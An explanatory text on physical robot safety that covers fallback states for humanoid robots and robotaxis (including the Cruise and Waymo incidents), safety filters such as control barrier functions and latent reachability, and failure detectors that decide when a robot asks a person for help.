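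If a robot takes 4 seconds to sit down and draws 500 watts while doing so, its backup battery needs to hold only 2,000 joules, or about half a watt-hour, which is far less than a phone battery holds. But a backup battery doesn't help if a knee motor has seized. The robot would then need a spare motor or a way to balance with its other joints.

The state a driverless car should aim for after a fault is called a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name is misleading. The industry defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level. A car stopped in a traffic lane can meet this definition.

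### Robots that fall without power

A walking robot that stops by cutting its power could fall on the person it was supposed to protect. Some humanoid robots now weigh almost 90 kg. If one is 1.8 metres tall and topples like a rigid pole from a lean of 5 degrees, it reaches the floor in about 1.3 seconds, and its head lands at about 7 metres per second. It can hit anyone within 1.8 metres. In the previous section's example, the robot began to stop when a person was 1.19 metres away, which is within that range.

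Mint describes how several makers reduce the danger of a falling robot. After a fault such as an unresponsive knee, Neura Robotics' 80 kg humanoid, 4NE1, first tries to regain its balance. If it can't, it collapses onto itself, according to the company's founder, David Reger. If it lands within half a metre of where it stood, the area in which it could hit someone shrinks from about 10 square metres to 0.8. A toddler holding on to its leg would still be in danger. Agility's humanoids work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. Dexmate uses a heavy wheeled base instead of legs and puts the battery and electronics in it. A robot that still has power can also sit or kneel before it switches off.

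A buyer comparing these designs would need to know how often each robot regains its balance and, when it falls, where and how hard it lands. The makers quoted by Mint don't give these figures. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that recent research covers control after hardware failures and falls, but that safety standards lag behind the technology.

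Mint also reports that one humanoid danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. The article doesn't mention whether anyone used a stop function, so these incidents can't show whether one would have helped. Makers said they knew of no one killed or seriously hurt by a humanoid. That is weak evidence of safety, because humanoids are only beginning to enter workplaces and some work behind barriers.

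Existing standards don't fully cover these machines. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial settings. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover them. According to ISO, it applies to industrial mobile robots with *actively controlled stability*, which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include robots with two or four legs and robots that balance on wheels.

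ZDNet Korea reports that the project won approval in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, with publication planned for around May 2028. The text is still a committee draft, so its requirements may change. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, explains in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let makers choose the technical means, so the standard may not specify whether a robot should fold up, sit down or stay on its feet. It also excludes household robots and hazards from dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal, so it won't cover a robot carrying near-boiling soup through a family kitchen.

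### A car that moved when it should have stayed

Driverless cars have a much longer record of operating in public. By December 2025, Waymo's cars alone had driven more than 100 million miles autonomously, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

The best-documented failure of a fallback involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent, and filed the report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. Koopman used the investigation to reconstruct what happened next.

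| Time after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car is moving at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 s | The software detects a slipping wheel and begins to stop the car |
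| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The car was in the right state at 1.78 seconds but stayed in it for only 0.05 seconds. According to Cruise, Exponent found that the wrong classification led the car to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software failed to recognize that the car was already in the outermost lane.

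Cruise's software had different responses for different collisions, but it misidentified this one. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so a system that checked only for broken parts would not have prevented the pull-over. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The car stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, and it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

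Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has determined where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it. He also recommends waiting briefly for remote staff. In this case, five seconds would have been enough for them to connect, and they could see and hear what had happened. Emergency responders later asked the staff to keep the car in place while they freed the woman. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the decision to make the cars pull over so quickly.

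### Cars that waited when they should have moved

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it's safe to go, and wait for an answer. Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

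Waymo has not disclosed how many remote operators it has per car. Suppose ten operators each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes. Waiting is a reasonable fallback for a single car, but the power cut affected hundreds of cars at the same time, all depending on the same staff.

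In its answers to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It began returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m., and at about 5:55 p.m. it suspended service and stepped up efforts to park or recall the rest. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

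*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of the consequences. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The agency acknowledges that it often can't separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, but in these cases dispatch records identify the cars that were in the way.

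Even after suspending its service, Waymo had to decide where its cars should go. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive told the mayor that all cars were parked or returning to base, and that "pull over may be best at times" because of the congestion. Some robotaxis were also blocking each other. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the robotics researcher Missy Cummings calls for rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

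Waymo now marks areas with a power cut so that its cars ask for confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also means that a person checks fewer of the cars' decisions. Cars can also keep driving when they should stop. In November 2026, California banned Waymo from freeways because its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The report doesn't link these incidents to the power-cut update, but they show why reducing the number of stalled cars can't be the only goal.

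A stopped car may also become harder to move. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes cars that idled in holiday traffic until their batteries ran out, and then blocked the road for hours. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November, after a storm left cars stuck on flooded streets.

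### Ranking the fallbacks for the soup

Stopping and waiting would have been better for the woman under the Cruise car, but it was the wrong response for a Waymo car in front of an ambulance. Designers therefore need to rank several fallback actions for each situation, and specify what each one requires and how long it stays safe. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) similarly recommends that automation teams define approved exit states for industrial robots, because stopping halfway through an action can create new risks.

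For a two-legged robot carrying near-boiling soup in a room with a toddler, part of the ranking might look like this:

| Situation | First choice | If that isn't possible |
|---|---|---|
| The child runs towards the robot | Brake gently and stand still, with the pot out of reach | Step away from the child if the way is clear |
| The cameras fail | Stand still and call an adult | Sit down slowly, holding the pot level |
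| The battery is almost empty | Put the pot on the nearest counter, then sit | Sit down slowly and call an adult |
| A knee motor fails | Lean on a counter and put the pot there | Fold down, tipping the pot away from the child |

The best action can change when a single part fails. Suppose that if the robot stands still, there is a 2% chance that the child runs into it and gets scalded. Walking to the counter carries a 1% risk while the cameras work, so the robot should walk. If the cameras fail, that risk might rise to 10%, and the robot should stand still.

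The robot can also stand still only for a limited time. If balancing draws 300 watts and the battery has 10 watt-hours left, the robot will fall in two minutes. Walking 3 metres to the counter and putting down the pot might take 15 seconds, so the robot can wait briefly for an adult, but it must keep enough charge to put the pot down itself.

The ranking only helps if the robot recognizes the situation. Suppose it bumps into something and estimates a 95% chance that it was a table leg. It should still stop and check, because a short delay does little harm and the next step could land on a child. If it can't tell what happened, it should default to the action that does the least harm when its best guess is wrong.

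The planning model may be the part that has failed, so the last-resort actions have to work without it. For example, the motion controller could fold the robot down when a joint stops responding. The safety controller could also receive a few simple signals, such as the weight in the robot's hands. If the robot is holding 4 kg, the safety controller could brake more gently, provided the longer stopping distance is safe.

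Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing such a plan by withdrawing the robot's authorization at random points in a task and comparing its behavior with the approved exit. In the kitchen, developers could use cold water and a doll. If the robot responds badly at one moment in 20, then 60 random interruptions have about a 95% chance of revealing the problem. Developers would also have to vary the circumstances, because interrupting one robot at a time would never reproduce a power cut that leaves hundreds waiting for the same operators.

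## Safety filters that change a robot's commands

Sitting down or waiting for an operator interrupts the task, and often a much smaller change would be enough. A robot carrying soup past a child could slow down or pass half a metre further away. A *safety filter* can make such changes to the policy's commands before the robot carries them out. A monitor predicts where each command would lead. If the result would be unsafe, a backup controller takes over or the filter substitutes the nearest safe command. Developers can add a filter to a finished policy without retraining it. Certified separation monitoring also reacts to distance, but it can only slow or stop the robot, whereas a filter can also steer it.

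### Switching to a backup

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. A decision module lets the complex controller run only while the simple one could still take over and keep the system safe.

Suppose a robot has to stay at least 0.5 m from a person who is standing still. It walks towards them at 1 m/s, and its backup controller brakes at 2 m/s², so stopping takes 0.25 m. If the module checks ten times a second, the robot can cover another 0.1 m before the next check, so the module has to switch to the backup controller when the robot is 0.85 m from the person. If the robot is carrying soup and the backup controller brakes half as hard, stopping takes 0.5 m and the module has to switch at 1.1 m.

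This calculation stays the same even if the complex controller is as unreliable as a newly trained VLA. But the backup has to work from every state in which the module might switch to it, including mid-stride for a two-legged robot.

### States from which failure is avoidable

Engineers can calculate a switching distance by hand when a robot brakes in a straight line, but not when an arm moves among a dozen objects. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is a general method for finding all the states from which the robot can still avoid failure. The designer first defines a margin, ℓ, which is negative when the robot has failed. Here it is the distance to the person minus 0.5 m. The value V of a state s is the smallest margin that will occur from then on if the robot always takes the best available action a:

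V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max over a of V(state after a) }

At 0.7 m and 1 metre per second, the robot's margin is still 0.2 m. But even if it brakes immediately, it will stop at 0.45 m, so V is −0.05 and failure is inevitable. At 0.8 m, V is +0.05 and the robot can still stop in time. The calculation also provides the backup controller, which always takes the action that leads to the highest V.

*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024) accounts for people's movement by describing reachability as a game in which a disturbance works against the robot. If a person may walk towards the robot at up to 0.5 metres per second, the robot has to brake and then back away at that speed before the gap stops shrinking. The gap shrinks by 0.56 m in that time, compared with 0.25 m if the person stands still, so the robot has to react when the person is 1.06 m away.

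Exact solutions quickly become too large to compute. With 100 values each for distance and speed, a computer has to evaluate 10,000 states. An arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven speeds, which makes 10²⁸ states at the same resolution. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V for such robots, but the approximation loses the exact guarantee.

### Changing the command as little as possible

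A filter that waits until the last safe moment has to intervene abruptly. A *control barrier function*, h, lets it intervene gradually instead. The function is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, so in this example h is also the distance minus 0.5 m. The filter requires every command to satisfy the condition

dh/dt ≥ −a × h

where dh/dt is how fast h changes and a determines how quickly the robot may use up its margin. If the person stands still, the robot may approach at no more than a × h. With a at 1 per second, the filter cuts a 1 metre per second approach to 0.7 when the robot is 1.2 m away, and to 0.1 when it is 0.6 m away. The permitted speed reaches zero at 0.5 m, so the robot never crosses the boundary.

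The filter picks the command closest to the policy's own among those that satisfy the condition. When the robot is 1.2 m from the person and the policy commands 1 m/s towards them and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter reduces only the forward speed, so the robot can still walk around them.

The value of a has to suit how hard the robot can brake. With a at 1, this robot starts slowing down at 1.5 m and never brakes harder than 1 metre per second squared. With a at 10, it keeps its full speed until 0.6 m and then has to brake at 10 metres per second squared, which is about the acceleration of gravity. If the motors can't brake that hard, the robot crosses the boundary even though the filter commanded a safe speed.

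Sometimes no command is safe. If the person walks towards the robot at 0.5 metres per second when they are 0.6 metres apart, the robot has to back away at 0.4 metres per second. If a kitchen counter blocks its way, the filter needs some other fallback.

### When the distance is wrong

The filter calculates h from sensor readings. Suppose the camera overestimates every distance by 0.3 m. When the person is 1.2 m away, the filter receives a distance of 1.5 m and allows the full speed of 1 m/s. About 1.2 seconds later, the robot crosses the 0.5 m limit at 0.3 m/s. Three seconds from the start, it is 0.25 m from the person, and it can end up 0.2 m away.

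The mathematical proof still holds because it applies to the state the filter calculated, and the measured distance never fell below 0.5 m. The person was actually 0.3 m closer than measured.

### Filters for vision-language-action models

*VLSA* describes a control barrier filter for VLAs. At the start of a task, a vision-language model identifies the object most likely to get in the robot's way. An object detector and depth cameras then locate this obstacle, and the program encloses it in an ellipsoid. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and h measures the gap between the two. Solving for the nearest safe command takes 0.356 milliseconds.

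The team tested the filter on π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, in 1,600 simulated runs with obstacles near the target or in the robot's path. The filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 82.9% to 31.1% and raised task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. Success rose because the unfiltered robot often knocked over obstacles, which then hid the target.

On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Avoiding an obstacle can move the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high above the table, and the policy may not recover. The hardware evidence consists of videos of a Franka arm doing two tasks. The arm hit the obstacles without the filter and avoided them with it, but the paper gives no success or collision rates for these tests.

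Almost a third of the simulated runs still had a collision, even though the paper proves that the gripper can't hit the obstacle. The proof assumes that the model identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. But the ellipsoid might leave out part of the obstacle, such as the handle of a mug, because the program removes noise by discarding the 20% of measured points farthest from the obstacle's centre. The proof also covers only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still hit something.

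A filter that locates an obstacle only once will have the wrong position if the obstacle moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that tracks every object at each step. The filter must not treat the object the robot is supposed to pick up as an obstacle, but asking a vision-language model to identify that object at every step would take too long. The researchers found that part of π0.5's attention, the mechanism by which it weighs different parts of the image, consistently falls on the object the robot is about to approach. Reading out this attention takes less than a millisecond. The filter treats everything else as an obstacle, and if the target is unclear, it treats the whole scene as an obstacle.

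Their tests, also in simulation, compared this filter with one that locates the obstacle once, as *VLSA* does. The table shows the results averaged over the benchmark's four groups of tasks.

| Obstacles | Result | No filter | Located once | Tracked at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | Runs with a collision | 82.3% | 20.8% | 27.4% |
| Standing still | Task success | 56.4% | 70.4% | 69.3% |
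| Moving | Runs with a collision | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% |
| Moving | Task success | 69.4% | 63.5% | 69.1% |

The filter that located the obstacle only once did slightly better when nothing moved, partly because the simulator gave it the exact position. When the obstacle moved, it was almost useless. Tracking reduced collisions in both cases, but it took 49 of the 50 milliseconds available between commands, even on a workstation with two powerful graphics processors. Park and colleagues also simplified the barrier condition, so they describe it as a practical safety margin and don't claim a formal proof.

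### Spills and other failures that are hard to define

A distance can't describe every failure. To prevent a spill, an engineer would need a formula for how liquid or loose objects move inside a container. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaced the formula with a *world model*, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict the results of actions. The network compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the *latent state*. People label the images that show a failure, and a classifier learns to recognize the latent states of those failures. The program then approximates V from the world model's predictions, so it can try out dangerous actions without a robot.

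In one simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. During a 28-step movement in which both blocks fell, the classifier detected the failure only at the last step, but the learned V had turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised the share with a safe lift from 64% to 80%. An alternative filter that limited the expected risk reduced the toppling rate to 22% at its strictest setting, but left 70% of the runs unfinished.

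The hardware test used a Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which the robot spilled the sweets. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it didn't learn to hold the open end up. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and 3 of those 4 spills involved a single sweet. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter. The researchers counted only runs in which the robot had grasped the bag, so these results don't show whether the filter affected task success.

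The same filter also worked with bags of a different colour, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. The world model's training data included no bags that moved that way. Gaps in the training data can also make the filter too cautious. In another simulation, the researchers left right turns out of a car's training data, and the filter then classified states as certain to end in a crash when a right turn would have avoided it.

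*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) points out that these filters assume the latent state contains the features that matter for safety. An ordinary camera image may not show that soup is close to boiling, so a filter that relies on such images could treat the soup as cold.

Later papers make latent filters easier to adapt. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) replaces the sudden switch to the backup with a smoother correction. In *AnySafe* (2025), a user can specify a new failure by supplying an image of it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains filters on constraints stated in words and tests them on three simulated tasks, with instructions such as avoiding a named obstacle.

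### Turning "keep the cup upright" into a constraint

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write the constraints for an ordinary control barrier filter. The robot first maps the objects in the scene. The model then answers questions about each one paired with the object in the gripper. If the robot is holding a cup of water, for example, the space above a laptop becomes a forbidden region with its own h. The model can also mark a situation as needing caution, which makes the robot approach the boundary more slowly.

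For "keep the cup upright", Brunke and colleagues use a penalty for tilting instead of a strict limit on rotation, which could leave the filter with no permissible command. For example, if an operator commands a tilt of 40 degrees per second and the filter minimizes (tilt − 40)² + 3 × tilt², the result is 10 degrees per second. The actual filter also has a penalty that pulls the cup back towards upright. In their test, the penalties reduced the gripper's median rotation speed by about 75%, but they don't guarantee that the cup stays level.

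The hardware tests used a remotely controlled Franka arm. The table shows the average share of time the robot was violating a constraint, over five runs for each case and filter.

| Object in the gripper | Nearby objects | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup of water | Laptop, books | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Lit candle | Balloons, paper towel | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |
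| Knife | Balloons, paper towel | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

In a separate user study, the filter didn't slow down people moving a bottle, who completed 132 tasks an hour with it and 120 without it. In a real kitchen, the filter also stopped learned policies from putting a pressurized can on a stove. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, general-purpose models controlling a robot often did not refuse a similar task. The filter works even when the policy doesn't refuse, because it keeps the can out of the space above the stove.

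However, the 0% in the table only shows that the robot obeyed the constraints it received. On a separate test with more than 50 constraints, the language model found 99% of the correct ones, but about 40% of those it proposed were wrong and would restrict the robot unnecessarily. The researchers had also tuned the prompt on their validation data until it reached the accuracy they wanted, so the model may do worse in an unfamiliar home. Nothing in the scenes moved unless the robot moved it, so the tests did not show how the system would handle a moving toddler.

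### What each guarantee assumes

Each of these filters can make a robot safer even when the filter's assumptions are only roughly true, but it guarantees safety only if those assumptions hold exactly or within stated bounds.

| Filter | What it promises | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The backup keeps the system safe | The sensors and predictions are right, the switch happens in time, and the backup works from that state |
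| Exact reachability | The robot avoids failure from any state with a positive V | The model covers every possible disturbance, the state is known, and the motors can carry out the backup action |
| Control barrier function | h never falls below zero | The robot starts in a safe state, h and its rate of change are correct, and the motors can always carry out some safe command |
| *VLSA* | The gripper never hits the chosen obstacle | As for a control barrier function, and the model picks the right obstacle and the ellipsoids fully enclose it and the gripper |
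| Latent filter | In theory, the robot does its best to avoid failure as the world model represents it | The world model, the classifier and the learned V are all accurate; the practical versions have no formal guarantee |
| Semantic filter | The robot stays out of the forbidden regions | As for a control barrier function, and the map is current and the language model lists the right constraints |

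One way to relax these assumptions is to add a *robust margin*. If the camera may be wrong by up to 0.3 m, the filter can subtract 0.3 m from every measured distance. The robot then stays at least 0.5 m away even when the camera overestimates by the full 0.3 m. When the camera is accurate, though, the robot stops at 0.8 m, which may be too far to hand someone a cup. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) describes how reachability can include worst-case uncertainty in the same way. The protection holds only while the error stays within the assumed bound.

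Learned filters can estimate their own uncertainty instead of using a fixed bound. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, treat situations where the world model is highly uncertain as hazards. A robot might therefore hold back before lifting an unfamiliar bag of sweets. They set the threshold for acceptable uncertainty using held-out data, and tested the filter in simulation and on a Franka arm. But a model's predictions can also be wrong when its estimated uncertainty is low. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses this by comparing each prediction with what the camera shows next. If the predictions have been poor, the filter considers a wider range of possible states and acts on the worst of them. The paper reports fewer failures in simulation and on hardware, although the filter can only adjust to an error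 after it has occurred.

A more cautious filter refuses more safe actions, so a fair comparison has to hold the number of missed hazards constant. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three designs this way. A filter with its own latent state, trained only on safety labels, refused about half as many safe actions as filters that shared a latent state with the planner. The shared states often grouped safe and hazardous actions together, so the filters had to refuse both.

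A margin can also grow with the age of the last observation, just as a protective stop with a slower trigger needs a larger separation distance. Labels from a vision model also go out of date. A child may have sat down next to a cushion on the floor since the model reported it two seconds ago, so the filter can keep a small distance from the cushion just after each report and widen it until the next one arrives. If reports are slow, the robot will spend much of its time waiting for them.

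## Detecting failure early and asking a person

A safety filter can keep a robot's arm away from a child, but it can't determine which of two tables the family meant, and it may not predict that the policy is about to drop the pot. In such cases the robot should often stop and ask someone. It has to detect the problem in time and avoid asking so often that people stop answering.

| Reason to intervene | What the program measures | How developers set the threshold |
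|---|---|---|
| The scene is unfamiliar | How far the policy's internal representation of the scene is from those in earlier runs | Few familiar runs should exceed it |
| The policy is failing | A failure score, usually learned from recordings of successes and failures | Few successful runs should exceed it, and most failed runs should |
| The instruction is ambiguous | The planner's confidence in each possible next step | The right step should usually reach it |

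Each problem can occur without the others. A robot may carry an unfamiliar saucepan safely, or drop one it has carried a hundred times. The instruction "put it on the table" is ambiguous in a house with two tables, even if the robot has a steady grip.

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system for handling ambiguous instructions. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The program then asks the model which option is right, and treats the probability the model assigns to each option's letter as its confidence in that option.

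These probabilities aren't reliable, because a language model can be 90% confident in a wrong answer. KnowNo corrects for this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses a model's past confidence in right answers to decide which options to keep.

Suppose the developers want to keep the right option at least 80% of the time. They have nine practice scenarios in which a person has marked the right option. The model's confidence in that option was 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10.

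1. Add one to the number of scenarios and multiply by the target: 10 × 0.8 = 8.
2. Take the eighth-highest confidence, 0.30, as the cut-off.
3. In a new scenario, keep every option with a confidence of at least 0.30.
4. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person.

When someone tells the robot to put the soup on the table, the model might give the kitchen table a score of 0.55, the coffee table 0.35 and the other options a combined 0.10. Two options remain, so the robot asks which table. If the kitchen table had scored 0.92, the robot would have taken the soup there without asking.

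The method works because the new scenario is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all ten. The right option falls below the cut-off only if the new scenario ranks ninth or tenth, and the chance of that is 20%. This holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, but a bad model leaves more options above the cut-off, so the robot asks for help more often.

Ren and colleagues used 400 practice scenarios. Labeling them took 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and about 4 hours for longer ones. For a task with several steps, they used the model's lowest confidence in a right answer at any step, so that the target applies to the whole task. The table shows the results on two real robots.

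| Robot and target | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm sorting toy food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials |
| Arm sorting toy food, 75% | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Mobile robot in an office kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Mobile robot in an office kitchen, 85% | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for correct plans only by asking for help in most trials, partly because the researchers made the tasks ambiguous on purpose. A simpler way of choosing the options needed help in 81% of the kitchen trials to reach the same rate of correct plans. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as the language model, the plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the help rate rose to 86%.

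### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is an average over scenarios like the ones used for calibration. Suppose 80% of those were clear instructions, where KnowNo leaves out the right option 10% of the time, and 20% were ambiguous ones, where it does so 35% of the time. The overall error rate is 15%, which meets the guarantee, but the rate for someone who always gives ambiguous instructions is more than twice that. In a home where half the instructions are ambiguous, the same robot would have an error rate of 22.5%.

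The robot can also be wrong without asking. If the only option above the cut-off is the wrong one, it carries that option out.

Ren and colleagues also assume that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen step, and that the person answers correctly. In the kitchen, 87% of plans were correct but only 76% of tasks were completed, because the robot failed to carry out some correct plans. If people also answered one question in ten wrongly, the completion rate could fall by up to 7 more percentage points at a help rate of 67%.

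*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds how much of the guarantee a robot loses when conditions change. The loss depends only on how much the distribution of the policy's errors changes. If the robot starts farther from the obstacles but makes the same kinds of errors, the guarantee still roughly holds.

The loss can be large and hard to notice. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested groups of language models without robots. When all the other models in a group gave the same wrong answer, conformal prediction kept the right answer in 74% of cases, down from 90%. On questions where the model had low confidence, the rate fell from 87% to 47%, but a supervisor monitoring the average would still have seen 76%.

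*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) reports that later work has extended KnowNo to teams of robots and added checks on whether the robot can carry out a step. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planner and sets the cut-off in much the same way as KnowNo.

### Detecting a failing policy

KnowNo doesn't work directly on a VLA, because a VLA outputs long sequences of movements in which small errors build up, while a planner chooses among a few named steps. Karli and colleagues point out that the policy may drift off course without making a single identifiable wrong choice.

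The simplest detectors compare the current scene with earlier ones. A VLA converts each camera image and instruction into a long list of numbers, and the detector measures how far this list is from the lists stored from earlier scenes. But a general-purpose robot encounters new things all the time, so treating everything unfamiliar as a failure would cause constant false alarms.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a vision-language-action model to predict whether a run will fail. In some simulated tasks, these activations moved into the same region whenever the robot was failing, regardless of the task. The network adds less than a millisecond to each step.

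The developers set the threshold with a form of conformal prediction. In a simplified version, they take the highest failure score from each of 19 successful runs and use the 18th-lowest of these as the threshold. A new successful run then has a 10% chance of causing a false alarm. This calculation uses no failed runs, so it can't show how many failures the detector will catch. *LM-X* (2026) also sets its threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate, but its alarm responds to a sudden rise in the model's uncertainty about its next movements.

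A common measure of such detectors is the chance that they score a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. On simulated tasks not in the training data, the better version of the *SAFE* network averaged 78%, and the best method based on distances between scenes averaged 74%. Simple measures of the VLA's uncertainty about its own output reached 54% to 62%.

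Karli and colleagues got better results from uncertainty by tracking how it changed over time. Their VLA produces movements as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text. A small network uses the uncertainty of each token to predict whether the robot needs help. They trained it on runs of a real robot arm in a toy kitchen, where an expert had marked every step that didn't contribute to the task.

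In familiar conditions, the network classified 88.7% of steps correctly. It caught 78.4% of the steps that needed help, and 80.0% of its requests were justified. A conformal threshold on a single uncertainty score caught slightly more, 81.8%, which met its target of missing no more than 20%. But only 32.3% of its requests were justified and its overall accuracy was 48.4%, which shows that a detector can meet its statistical target and still be of little practical use.

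The training labels also affect how often the robot asks for help. The network trained on step-by-step labels averaged 0.7 requests in a successful run and 7.1 in a failed one. A version trained only on whether each run succeeded averaged 0.1 and 1.6 requests, but detected only 18.5% of the steps that needed help.

### New tasks, real robots and seconds of warning

Failure detectors do much worse on real robots with new tasks. In the real-world test of *SAFE*, a Franka arm carried out 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures recorded for each. No method scored above 64% on the tasks held back from training, where guessing would score 50%. The false-alarm rate also exceeded the guaranteed limit on three of the five benchmarks, because scores on the new tasks differed from those used for calibration.

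An alarm is also of little use after the failure. In two real-robot examples from *SAFE*, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a detection only if it comes no later than the mistake. The paper's detector, VLA-TuG, learns only from the part of each failed run before the mistake, so that it picks up early signs of failure rather than the aftermath.

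The score is the share of failures detected in time, averaged over all false-alarm rates up to 40%. A detector that picked runs at random and raised the alarm at the start of each would score 20%.

| Detector | Simulation, familiar skills | Simulation, new skills | Real arm, familiar tasks | Real arm, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from earlier scenes (Mahalanobis) | 71.2 | 15.9 | 43.0 | 19.6 |
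| *SAFE* network (LSTM version) | 62.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 25.1 |
| VLA-TuG | 67.8 | 39.0 | 47.6 | 25.8 |

The distance method was the best of these three on familiar skills in simulation but worse than random on new ones. VLA-TuG had a clear advantage on new skills in simulation, but it was only slightly better than random on a new task with the real arm. The real-arm figures are noisy because each test had only 12 to 14 successful runs to set the threshold.

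More than half of the failures on the real arm were missed grasps, which happened an average of 4.7 seconds into the run. Even a perfect detector that raised an alarm at the start of the run would have given, on average, less than five seconds to respond to these failures.

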